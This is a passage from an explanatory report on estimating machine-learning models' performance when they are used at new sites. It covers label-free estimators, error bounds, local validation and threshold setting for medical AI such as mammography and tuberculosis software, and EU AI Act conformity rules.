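| A fault set half the records to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

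Each method did well when its own assumption held, but when both changes happened together, both did worse than assuming that performance had not changed.

Leest and colleagues propose finding the fault in the system's logs and reproducing it on old labelled data, where its effect can be measured. A hospital could do something similar for a known change of equipment. If its new protocol uses thicker CT slices, it could merge the slices of old labelled scans and run the tool on them again. This would measure the effect of slice thickness, but not of any other differences between the machines.

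### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Other estimators don't require anyone to identify the shift. Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the largest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest estimator, average confidence, takes the mean over m new cases:

estimated accuracy = (1/m) Σ max_k f_k(x_i)

where f_k(x_i) is the probability the model gives to answer k for case i. If the mean is 0.90, the estimate is 90%. This is correct if the model is calibrated at the new site, but neural networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data.

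Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has two steps:

1. On labelled cases from the original site, choose a cut-off t so that the share of cases with confidence below t equals the model's error rate.
2. At the new site, take the share of cases below t as the estimated error rate.

If the model gets 80 of 1,000 labelled cases wrong, t is set so that 80 of those cases have confidence values below it. If 13% of the cases at the new site fall below t, the estimated accuracy there is 87%. For ATC to work, the confidence values don't have to be true probabilities, but the share of cases below t must match the error rate at both sites.

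On a benchmark of satellite images, ATC's estimates were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.8 for average confidence. On most of the other image and text benchmarks, its average error was below 5 points. The exception was a set of tests in which familiar categories contained subtypes the model had never seen, where ATC was off by 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset. A region with an unfamiliar form of a disease, or a city with unfamiliar vehicles, presents the same difficulty.

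Another method is to train a second copy of the model from a different random starting point and use the share of cases on which the two disagree as the estimated error rate. But models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which this method can't detect. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) more broadly criticizes estimators that draw all their evidence from the model under test, because a shift can bias that evidence too. Its method adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second source of evidence.

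ATC is also hard for hospitals to use because it requires the model's confidence on each case and labelled cases from the original site, and usually only the provider has both. The hChestXR researchers had only yes-or-no answers, so they could not have used any of these confidence-based methods.

### How large the errors are

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects a model's confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. It then averages several measures of confidence. The researchers tested MOVAL in 6,572 settings across six tasks and report that it cut estimation error by 43% in real-world classification.

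The classification task was to identify skin lesions in seven datasets from other institutions. MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.9 points on average, compared with 20.8 for estimates from uncorrected confidence. A 3.9-point error would be tolerable for many purposes.

Results varied much more when the models had to outline structures on MRI scans. For brain lesions, MOVAL's estimate of the F1 score was off by 2.1 points on artificially distorted images but by 25.5 points on real images from 12 other scanners. An estimator that passes a test with simulated noise and blur may still fail on a different scanner. For the prostate, the error on scans from other institutions was 1.6 points, so a good result for one organ is weak evidence about another.

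Accuracy was the easiest metric to estimate. Across the three classification tasks, MOVAL's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. This is a drawback for screening, because accuracy is not very informative when few people have the disease.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise users to check that both sites define the labels in the same way, serve similar populations and, ideally, have similar prevalence. A new region often has a different population, so MOVAL is better suited to a new scanner in a familiar population. The researchers recommend a manual review or extra labels if the estimated performance falls below the acceptable level, the confidence measures disagree, or the estimated prevalence looks very different. These checks are sensible, but a model that is confidently wrong in a consistent way might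 pass all of them.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports many such failures in sea radar. The researchers used 71 sets of radar echoes from a database built by China's Naval Aviation University, which cover seas of varying roughness off the Chinese coast. They trained each of eight detectors on one set and estimated its error rate on the other 70. With two classes, target and clutter, five established estimators, including average confidence and ATC, were off by an average of 27 to 32 percentage points. The average gives equal weight to each band of true error rates, so conditions in which a detector failed badly count as much as the more common mild ones. The estimators were least accurate when detectors failed badly, and they greatly underestimated the error rate in those conditions.

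Zang and colleagues' own method reduced the error to between 2 and 4 points by comparing the detector's outputs with the class shares in the training data. Suppose half the training examples were targets and targets are equally common at the new site. If the detector reports targets in only 10% of cases there, at least 40% of its answers must be wrong, however confident it is. With five classes, the method was off by 6 to 10 points.

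The improvement depends on that condition, which was reasonable for these recordings but would not hold in a region with a different disease rate. There, the method would count a real change in prevalence as model error. For the invented tool, it would always infer a broken scanner rather than a rise in disease.

### Bounds on the error

A cautious user may prefer an upper limit on the error rate to a best guess. The classic limit comes from work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. In a standard form given by Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, it is

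error at T ≤ error at S + disc + λ

The term disc, for discrepancy, is the largest increase, from the old site to the new one, in how often the model disagrees with any one classifier in a chosen family. The term λ is the smallest sum of error rates at the two sites that any single classifier in the family could achieve. If no classifier in the family can do well at both sites, λ is large and the old results are a poor guide.

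Both terms are hard to use. Estimating λ generally requires the missing labels from the new site, and computing the discrepancy can take an impractical amount of time even for simple families. Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective can remove the error at S from the limit, but λ remains.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) explains another weakness of older versions of the limit. These versions measure the distance between two sites by how well a classifier can tell their data apart. If the classifier can do so perfectly, the distance reaches its maximum of 1, and the limit allows an error rate of 100%. The chest X-ray networks that could recognize each hospital from its images suggest that this would happen easily in medicine.

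Rosenfeld and Garg replace that worst case with a narrower one. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on data from the original site and to disagree with it as often as possible at the new site. If even a determined critic can't disagree much more at the new site, the model's error probably hasn't grown much either. The bound is

error at T ≤ error at S + (disagreement at T − disagreement at S) + sampling allowance

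Suppose a model has a 5% error rate at the original site, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of cases there and 21% at the new site. Disagreement rises by 18 points, so the first two terms add up to 23%. With 2,000 cases from each site and 99% confidence, the sampling allowance adds 7.6 points, so the error rate at the new site should be at most about 31%. This assumes that the model's disagreement with the true answers rises between the sites by no more than its disagreement with the critic.

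The bound was tested on 11 image datasets. The table compares it with earlier estimators, excluding models trained to make the two sites' data look alike.

| Method | Average distance from the true error rate | Shifts in which the true error rate was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Disagreement bound | 15.0 points | 99% |
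| Disagreement bound without the sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% |

ATC's estimates were closer to the true performance on average, but they were too optimistic about 70% of the time. The bound was rarely too optimistic, but it underestimated performance by a wide margin. A model that met a hospital's standard might therefore have a bound that fell below it.

The bound is less reliable when developers have deliberately trained a model so that its internal features don't reveal which of the two sites the data came from. The critic then has little to disagree about, even if the model's answers are wrong. For such models the bound held in only 75% of shifts. A buyer who wants to use the bound should ask how the provider trained the model.

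Some theorists question whether the worst case is the right starting point. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) note that many models work well on data very different from their training data. They instead assume that some set of features links the two sites, and ask what data is needed to find those features.

Suppose a model could sort cases by either of two features. If only one predicts the answer at the original site, the old labelled data are enough to choose it. If both do, unlabelled data from the new site may still help, because the cases there may resemble the old ones on only one feature. But if the new cases resemble the old ones on both features, and the features predict opposite answers, choosing between them requires labels from the new site. A few may be enough, since they are needed only to choose between two features. The theory assumes that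 a feature linking the two sites exists, and a hospital would still have to justify that assumption.

### How many labels a guarantee takes

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels it takes to replace an assumption with a guarantee. Their result is for prediction sets, which are lists of plausible answers meant to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. The researchers require this probability for each class separately, so that success on common classes can't hide failure on rare ones.

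Unlabelled data can't determine the right threshold for each class without assumptions about the shift. A method can always include the right answer by listing every possible answer, but that is useless. In one test, researchers applied a system for recognizing human actions to another dataset recorded with a different sensor. Sets of answers designed to contain the right one 90% of the time did so about 50% of the time, and almost never for the worst class.

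With K classes and a tolerance of ε on each threshold, the number of labels needed per class grows in proportion to log K / ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples it. In an example with 60 kinds of action, each class needed 74 labelled cases before every class had a usable threshold with 95% confidence. Even with that many labels, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from a simpler method without the joint guarantee.

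By the same formula, a yes-or-no tool needs 42 labelled cases of each class. At 2% prevalence, a hospital would have to label about 2,100 randomly chosen scans to find 42 people with the disease. Forty-two cases per class is the minimum for a usable prediction set, and a precise estimate of sensitivity would take more.

### When an estimate can decide something

A site can make some decisions without labels because they depend on something it can observe directly. If a hospital can follow up only 8% of the people it scans, it can't use a tool at a threshold that flags 12%, whatever the reason for the flags.

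Unlabelled data can also provide firm evidence when combined with one reliable outside fact. If a disease registry shows that prevalence among the people scanned is still 2%, a tool that flags 12% of them must be wrong about at least 10% of everyone scanned. A hospital that accepts an error rate of at most 7% can reject the current set-up immediately. It can't use the same reasoning to approve a tool, because a tool that flags 2% could be flagging all the wrong people.

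An estimate is more reliable as a basis for decisions when the change is well understood, such as a new scanner used for the same patients, and the method has already given accurate results for that product and kind of change. It could then justify a reversible step, such as running the tool silently alongside the radiologists. Estimates can also help a company with 50 sites choose which to test first, and repeated estimates can warn of a possible drop in performance once a tool is in use.

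A high performance estimate should not be the only reason to let a tool influence patients' care or a vehicle's driving. The estimators tend to overestimate performance, and the radar results suggest that they do so most when a model is failing. A low estimate deserves a quicker response, because acting on one that turns out to be wrong usually causes only a delay and some unnecessary checking.

The invented hospital could get a better answer by having radiologists examine only 20 randomly chosen flagged scans. They should find about 12 true cases if only prevalence had risen, and about three if the scanner were at fault. Distinguishing that 15% from the 27% estimated by importance weighting would take about 80 scans. Neither check would find the patients whom the tool had missed, because that requires labels for unflagged scans as well.

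## Testing at the new site and setting local thresholds

To find the cases that a tool misses, a hospital needs a planned test that includes true answers for unflagged scans as well as flagged ones. The hospital can also use the results to set its own threshold.

### Planning the test

The hospital should first write down what it wants to know and how large a drop in performance it will accept. For the invented scan reader, it might ask whether version 2.1, at its usual threshold of 0.6, finds at least 85% of cases and flags no more than 8% of the people scanned. The 85% limit allows a five-point drop from the claimed 90%, and 8% is the most the clinics can follow up. Staff should set both limits before they see any results, because a hospital that has already bought a tool and trained people to use it may be tempted to accept 82%.

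*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends starting in "silent mode", in which the tool runs on every eligible scan but nobody who treats patients sees its output. This protects patients if the threshold is wrong, as it was in Google's silent run in London. It also stops the tool's alerts from influencing the labels, as they may have done in the Dublin embolism study. Staff can also count the scans that never reach the tool. A hospital with stored scans and known diagnoses can get results much sooner by testing on those, but that won't expose a faulty connection to the live system.

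Everyone in the test needs a diagnosis from the same reference method, whatever the tool's output. If doctors biopsy only the people the tool flags, they won't find the cases it missed, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Diagnosing everyone this way is expensive. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of tuberculosis software, accepts diagnosing a random sample of unflagged people instead of all of them, provided that the calculation accounts for the sampling.

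Suppose the invented tool reads 10,000 scans, and the hospital labels all 670 people it flags and a random 1,000 of the other 9,330. Each of those 1,000 represents 9.33 unflagged people, so if two of them have the disease, the tool has missed about 19 people in all. With 180 correct flags, its estimated sensitivity is about 91%. But even if the true sensitivity is 90%, about 6% of such samples will contain five or more missed cases, which gives an estimate of 79% or lower.

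Labels from experts need checking too. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and agreed unanimously on only 52. Incomplete testing creates similar uncertainty. In a survey in Lesotho that Chen and colleagues cite, estimated tuberculosis prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the researchers accounted for people whose status was unconfirmed.

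The hospital also needs to know how well its radiologists do without the tool on the same patients. If the radiologists and the tool each find 125 of 139 cases, they may have missed the same 14 people or as many as 28 between them. If the misses don't overlap, using both would find every case, even though the tool alone finds no more cases than the radiologists.

### How many cases the test needs

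To measure a sensitivity s to within d either way, with 95% confidence, the number of true cases needed is

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

With sensitivity s = 0.9 and margin of error d = 0.05, n is 138.3, so the hospital needs 139 people with the disease. If 2% of the people it scans have the disease, it has to label scans from about 7,000 people. Those scans would also be enough to estimate specificity to within about half a percentage point, because nearly all of them come from people without the disease.

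The table gives figures from *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 World Health Organization toolkit for programmes that use software to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It uses the same five-point margin and rounds 138.3 down.

| Expected sensitivity | True cases needed | People to test at 0.5% prevalence | At 2% | At 10% |
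|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 138 | 27,600 | 6,900 | 1,380 |
| 80% | 246 | 49,200 | 12,300 | 2,460 |
| 70% | 323 | 64,600 | 16,150 | 3,230 |

WHO assumes a price of $13 per laboratory test, so testing 6,900 people would cost about $90,000. A single site processing ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need almost three years.

Choosing people whose diagnosis the hospital already knows is much cheaper. In this case-control design, 138 people with the disease and 138 without it are enough. But WHO warns that they may not resemble the people who will come for screening. Cases from a clinic's files tend to be more advanced, which makes the tool look more sensitive. The hospital also can't learn from this design how common the disease is, so it has to get that figure elsewhere before it can calculate how likely a flagged person is to have the disease.

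Even 139 cases may be too few. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% has about an even chance of scoring below 90% in the test, which would put the lower end of the interval below the 85% limit. By the same approximation, the hospital would need about 280 cases to give such a tool an 80% chance of passing.

The formula doesn't work if the test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of error of zero. The rule of three covers this situation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A tool that finds all 30 cases in a test might still miss 10% of cases in the long run, and a robot that completes 60 runs without dropping anything might still drop something in one run out of 20. The bound requires independent trials, and 60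 runs with the same box on the same afternoon are hardly independent.

In the sampling example, a hospital that found no missed cases among its 1,000 unflagged people could not rule out a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, there would be 28 missed cases among all 9,330, and sensitivity would be 87%.

### Why the next hospital may be far from the average

A buyer may see an average from several hospitals, with a narrow confidence interval, and take it as a forecast for its own. But a confidence interval shows only how precisely the study has measured the average. A prediction interval shows where the result at one more hospital is likely to fall, and it is wider because hospitals really do differ. If k hospitals have each measured their own performance precisely, and their results have a standard deviation of τ, the 95% intervals are roughly

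confidence interval = average ± 2 × τ/√k

prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(τ² + τ²/k)

Suppose 16 hospitals have an average sensitivity of 85% and a standard deviation of 6 points. The confidence interval runs from 82% to 88%, but the prediction interval runs from 73% to 97%. With results from a thousand hospitals, the confidence interval would become very narrow, but the prediction interval would hardly change.

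Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital. Other researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. Its calibration varied even more. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the prediction interval ran from 23 to 189. A new hospital could therefore expect anything from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many, and it would need its own data to find out where in that range it falls.

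### One product on three mammography machines

In the Swiss mammography study, Blum and colleagues did this kind of test by running one CE-marked product, iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1, on 22,673 stored mammograms from six screening sites. They counted 130 cancers as true cases, 115 found by screening and 15 diagnosed within the following year.

The researchers chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For all the images together, that threshold was 23. They then repeated the calculation for each make of machine.

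| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| **Own threshold** | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
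| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% | 87.7% |

At the common threshold, the product flagged nearly five times as large a share of Siemens images as of Philips images. Staff could have seen this within weeks, without waiting for diagnoses. The women imaged on the different machines were broadly similar, and adjusting for age, breast density and other factors still left a mean score of about 6 on Philips machines and 16 on the others.

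Separate thresholds reduced the number of flags by almost a third and raised the number of cancers detected by two, with four more on Philips machines and two fewer on Siemens machines. The rise in sensitivity on Philips machines from 65.7% to 77.1% therefore depends on four women. Because there were only 35 cancers on Philips machines, the 95% confidence intervals for those two figures are very wide, from 48% to 81% and from 60% to 90%.

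Blum and colleagues also measured each threshold's performance on the same images they had used to choose it. A threshold of 16 worked best for these 35 cancers, partly by luck, and would probably do a little worse on the next 35. They resampled the data 10,000 times and got similar results, but every resample drew on the same women. They had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on half of the images and test them on the other half. The programme could now test the thresholds on images from later years.

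Measuring a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points takes 139 cancers for each make of machine. Two years of images from the Philips machines included 35 cancers, so the programme would need about eight years of images. Archived mammograms could supply some of these immediately, if they were taken on the same machines.

The Youden index also involves a value judgement. It gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, but the study had 173 women without cancer for every woman with it. Choosing a threshold this way therefore means accepting up to 173 false flags to find one more cancer. A programme short of radiologists might reasonably accept fewer.

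On the Philips machines, current screening by radiologists had found 33 of the 35 cancers, while the product flagged 27, even with a threshold set for those machines. Across all machines, radiologists sent 6.3% of mammograms to a joint discussion, about half the 12.7% that the product flagged. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because most of the cancers counted were ones they had found. Of the 15 cancers that screening had missed, the product flagged 10.

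### What to do about a poor result

The right response depends on what has gone wrong.

| Option | Can help if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The scores have shifted but still rank patients well | The tool no longer separates sick people from healthy ones |
| Recalibration | The predicted risks are too high, too low or too extreme | The ranking is poor, or the hospital has too few outcomes to fit the correction |
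| Image harmonization | A known change in equipment or settings altered the images | The new images lack detail, or look different because the patients are different |
| Local fine-tuning | The hospital has enough labels and the provider cooperates | The labels are few or reflect local habits |
| Non-use on one machine | The tool works well on the others | That machine serves most of the patients |

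Setting a new threshold is the cheapest option, but separate thresholds can confuse people who see the scores. Radiologists often read images from several machines. A score of 28 falls below the threshold for Siemens images, but it was the median score for cancers found by screening on Philips images. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who doesn't know this may dismiss a suspicious finding. The programme could avoid the problem by showing only the flag or by putting all the scores on a common scale.

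Recalibration provides such a scale. It changes the predicted risks without changing the order in which the model ranks patients. A common version uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a risk p:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital fits a and b to its own patients' outcomes. Changing a raises or lowers every risk, while a b below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle. For the COVID-19 model, the average value of b was 0.5. If a is 0, that value changes a predicted risk of 90% to 75% and a risk of 10% to 25%.

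If only prevalence has changed, b is 1 and the hospital can calculate a from the old and new prevalence, without labelling individual patients. For example, if prevalence falls from 2% to 0.5%, a predicted risk of 20% is corrected to about 6%. If the scanner has changed too, this correction will be wrong.

Image harmonization alters new images to look more like those the model learned from. Software might smooth a sharp CT image or adjust its brightness, and such changes helped in several of the lung CT studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed. But no processing can restore a nodule that thick slices have blurred away. If the new hospital's patients have more lung disease, matching the average brightness of their scans to that of the training scans could also hide part of the disease. A screening programme can avoid software corrections by buying one make of machine for every site, a possibility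 Blum and colleagues raise.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on local cases. Youssef and colleagues argue that even a small amount of local data can be valuable. They cite a model for spotting patients who are getting worse, which researchers adapted to COVID-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. About a thousand labelled frames were enough to adapt the taxi's lidar detector to the Japanese bus. The hospital must keep some labelled cases out of training so it can test the adapted model. The provider's accuracy figures no longer apply after fine-tuning, and the change may require new approval.

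Leaving out the Philips machines would have excluded a quarter of the Swiss mammograms. On the other two makes, the product with separate thresholds would have found 4.97 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the radiologists' 4.85. This assumes that every woman it flagged went for further tests, and it flagged far more women than the programme recalls now. Radiologists would read Philips images as before, so the programme would save less work and have to run two procedures. Blum and colleagues suspect that the product had too little training on Philips images. If so, more training by the provider might eventually make it usable on those machines.

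### Tuberculosis thresholds in different countries

Evidence on local thresholds is unusually good for tuberculosis software, because health programmes use the same products in very different places. The software gives each chest X-ray a score, and people who score above the threshold provide sputum for a laboratory test. WHO has recommended such software since 2021 as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. In the studies behind the recommendation, the accuracy of the same product at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. WHO therefore considers it "essential" to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population.

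*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on 52,835 people screened in Uganda with a product called qXR. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, qXR had an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and specificity of 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and cut specificity to 83.6%. The paper also cites a South African survey in which a threshold of 0.18 was low enough for 90% sensitivity.

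The Ugandan figures depend on the assumption that 0.1% of the people who scored below 0.1 had tuberculosis. These people made up 83% of the total, and the researchers did not ask them for sputum. If the true share was 0.3%, the same as the estimated national prevalence, sensitivity at the manufacturer's threshold was only 65.6%. By the rule of three, the team would have had to test about 1,000 low scorers and find no tuberculosis in any of them to rule out a share that high.

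A programme in Manila based its threshold partly on laboratory capacity, as Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026) describe in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*. The team screened up to 87 people a day, and the laboratory could test samples from 30 of them, or about 35%. Radiologists had been referring the same share before the software was introduced. The team ran the software, CAD4TB 7, on 641 stored X-rays and found that it would refer 35% of people at a threshold of about 27.

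The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss as few cases as possible. After two weeks, the software was referring more people than the laboratory could test, so they raised it to 28. Eight months later, they reviewed 340 confirmed cases with scores of 28 or more and chose a threshold of 32, which would have missed seven of these cases and saved 402 tests, or 57 for each missed case. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 cases and saved 1,579 tests, or 18 for each missed case.

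This method is quick and needs no research study, but it can't measure sensitivity properly. People who scored below the threshold usually gave sputum only if they had symptoms, so the programme does not know how many cases it missed among them.

Performance varies with patients' characteristics as well as by country. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds for particular populations reduced the differences in performance between countries and groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people who had previously had tuberculosis.

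A new threshold may not be enough when some patients have had tuberculosis before, because the disease leaves scars that can look like active disease. In a South African comparison cited by Chen and colleagues, qXR's specificity at a threshold of 0.5 was 87% in people without previous tuberculosis and 37% in people with it. A higher threshold for people with scars would reduce false alarms but could also lead to missed recurrences. In people with HIV, the software may miss tuberculosis because the disease may leave little trace on the X-ray. Chen and colleagues warn that a low score must never delay a laboratory test for these patients.

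Setting separate thresholds for narrower groups can help where the score still ranks people well, but the gain may be small. In Uganda, an abnormal X-ray was less likely to mean tuberculosis in an older woman than in a young man. Sung and colleagues estimated that 2% of laboratory tests would be positive at a score of 0.47 among men under 40 and at 0.89 among women aged 40 and over. Separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Each group also needs enough true cases to set and test its threshold.

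A threshold means little without the product and version it applies to. Chen and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89.1% across 12 commercial products. After an update to one of them, Lunit, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. A country that copies a neighbour's threshold therefore has to use the same software version, and should still expect to adjust the threshold.

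### Whether local tests should replace external validation

Youssef and colleagues propose that hospitals test every model locally before use and at regular intervals afterwards. They argue that external validation cannot establish that a model is safe or useful, and "may not even be necessary". Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the model. The usual measures, such as AUC, do not show whether the model leads to better decisions. Many models also rely on data about how a hospital works. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between those cities.

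Van Calster and colleagues accept much of this. They think no prediction model is ever truly validated, and they too recommend a local study before a hospital starts using one. But they want more external validation, at many sites, to measure how much performance varies. The two groups therefore disagree about whether results from elsewhere are still worth collecting.

Those results matter most before a purchase, because a hospital can't run a full local test of every product on the market and needs some reason to choose which ones to test. External results from many sites also show how far a new site's performance is likely to be from the average, which a hospital can't learn by testing a product only on its own patients.

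The main practical objection to local testing is the time, money and staff it takes, especially for small hospitals. A hospital that scans 2,000 people a year at 2% prevalence has 40 true cases a year. It would need three and a half years to collect 139 cases, and the provider might well release a new version before then. If the tool found 36 of the 40 cases in the first year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 76% to 97%. The Manila team raised a similar objection to WHO's toolkit. Carnimeo and colleagues call the toolkit the most rigorous approach but say that it could be impractical for programmes without the time, money or research staff.

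A small test can still detect a large drop in sensitivity. Suppose a hospital has 35 true cases and decides in advance to reject any tool that misses eight or more. It would wrongly reject a tool with 90% sensitivity only 2% of the time, and it would correctly reject one with 65% sensitivity 96% of the time. But it would reject a tool with 80% sensitivity only 40% of the time, so a larger test is needed where a drop from 90% to 80% matters.

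WHO allows several sites to join one study if they serve the same kind of people under the same conditions. Hospitals with the same scanner and software version could pool their cases this way. For programmes with very little money, Chen and colleagues suggest a minimum: record the software version, track how many people the tool refers, periodically test a random sample that includes unflagged people, and decide beforehand what result will trigger a closer look. WHO also advises programmes to keep checking tuberculosis software after the first calibration.

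Youssef and colleagues think a small hospital could not skip the local test even if a similar hospital has already done it, because nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are. Two hospitals with similar patients may also have different equipment and procedures. Youssef and colleagues would still require a pilot phase.

A small hospital gets a better estimate of a tool's sensitivity by combining its own result with the external record than by relying on either alone. In the example of 16 hospitals, the average sensitivity was 85% and the standard deviation between hospitals was 6 points. A local test with 35 cases has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the two sources get roughly equal weight. If the tool detects 77% of the local cases, the best estimate of its sensitivity there is about 81%. With 139 local cases, the hospital's own result would get about three-quarters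 of the weight.

The calculation assumes that the new hospital resembles those in the record. The Swiss programme could not have made that assumption for its Philips machines, because the provider had not published how many Philips images the product was trained on. For a machine like that, the hospital has to rely almost entirely on its own cases, however few there are.

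## Conformity assessment of products used in new settings

Official approval of a product usually doesn't settle whether it will perform as claimed at a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner and few cases of its own. Regulators approve a product for a described use, based on evidence from some places and machines, but the approval also covers any others that fit the description. In EU law, this pre-sale procedure is called conformity assessment. The nearest US equivalent is FDA clearance or approval.

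Suppose the provider of an AI scan reader tested version 2.1 on scanner makes A and B, and a hospital owns make C. Whether the approval covers C depends largely on how the provider described the product.

### Who decides where a product is meant to work

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under other EU law. Most diagnostic software is in this group. The rest are for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text as lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

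Article 10(4) is the rule most relevant to new settings. Under it, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must take account of the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. The Act doesn't mention scanners here, but the machine that produces the images is plausibly part of the functional setting.

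Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting. A provider that trained its tool in Texas and tested it in Portugal could not use this presumption for a Portuguese hospital, but could still try to show compliance in another way. The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so it does not establish that the tool is accurate. Article 42(1) sets no minimum number of cases, so the 35 cancers on Philips machines in the Swiss mammography study might count as data reflecting that setting, though they were too few to measure sensitivity well.

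Both articles refer to the intended setting, which the provider defines. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. If a provider promises results on "all major scanners" in a brochure, it widens the intended purpose and needs data that covers those scanners. A provider that names only A and B needs less data but gives up customers who own C.

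A vague description is more convenient for the provider. Instructions that refer only to "CT images" seem to cover C, and a hospital can't tell from them that nobody tried C. In principle, Article 10(4) still requires suitable data for such a broad purpose, but someone has to notice that the data for C are missing.

### What the provider must declare

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. The provider chooses the metrics and must declare them, with the results, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the accuracy users can expect and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. An untested make of scanner is arguably such a circumstance, though a provider could reply that it had no evidence of a problem.

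Two other items would help the hospital more, but the provider has to include them only "when appropriate". One is performance for particular groups of people. The other is specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data. The second item would cover the number of test hospitals, their countries and the makes of scanner.

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the hardware on which the provider intends the system to run, and how the system interacts with outside hardware. For the scan reader, the intended hardware is the computer, and the outside hardware would include the scanner. The documentation also covers the origin of the datasets and contains dated and signed test reports. The provider writes it for authorities and independent assessors, and the Act does not require anyone to show it to a hospital, but a buyer can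 ask for the relevant pages before signing a contract.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Many high-risk AI systems will never be checked by a notified body. Notified bodies are organizations, often private companies, that governments have authorized to check products against EU law.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in crowds | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
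| Other listed uses, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | Whoever the machinery regulation requires, under AI rules still to be added to it | 2 August 2028 |

A company that trained a hiring tool on French applicants and sells it in Poland would decide for itself whether its data reflect Polish applicants. A national authority could challenge that decision later, but nobody outside the company has to examine it before the tool is sold.

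EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, and that body will check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. Some other product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows official standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk product keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if the standards are missing or inadequate.

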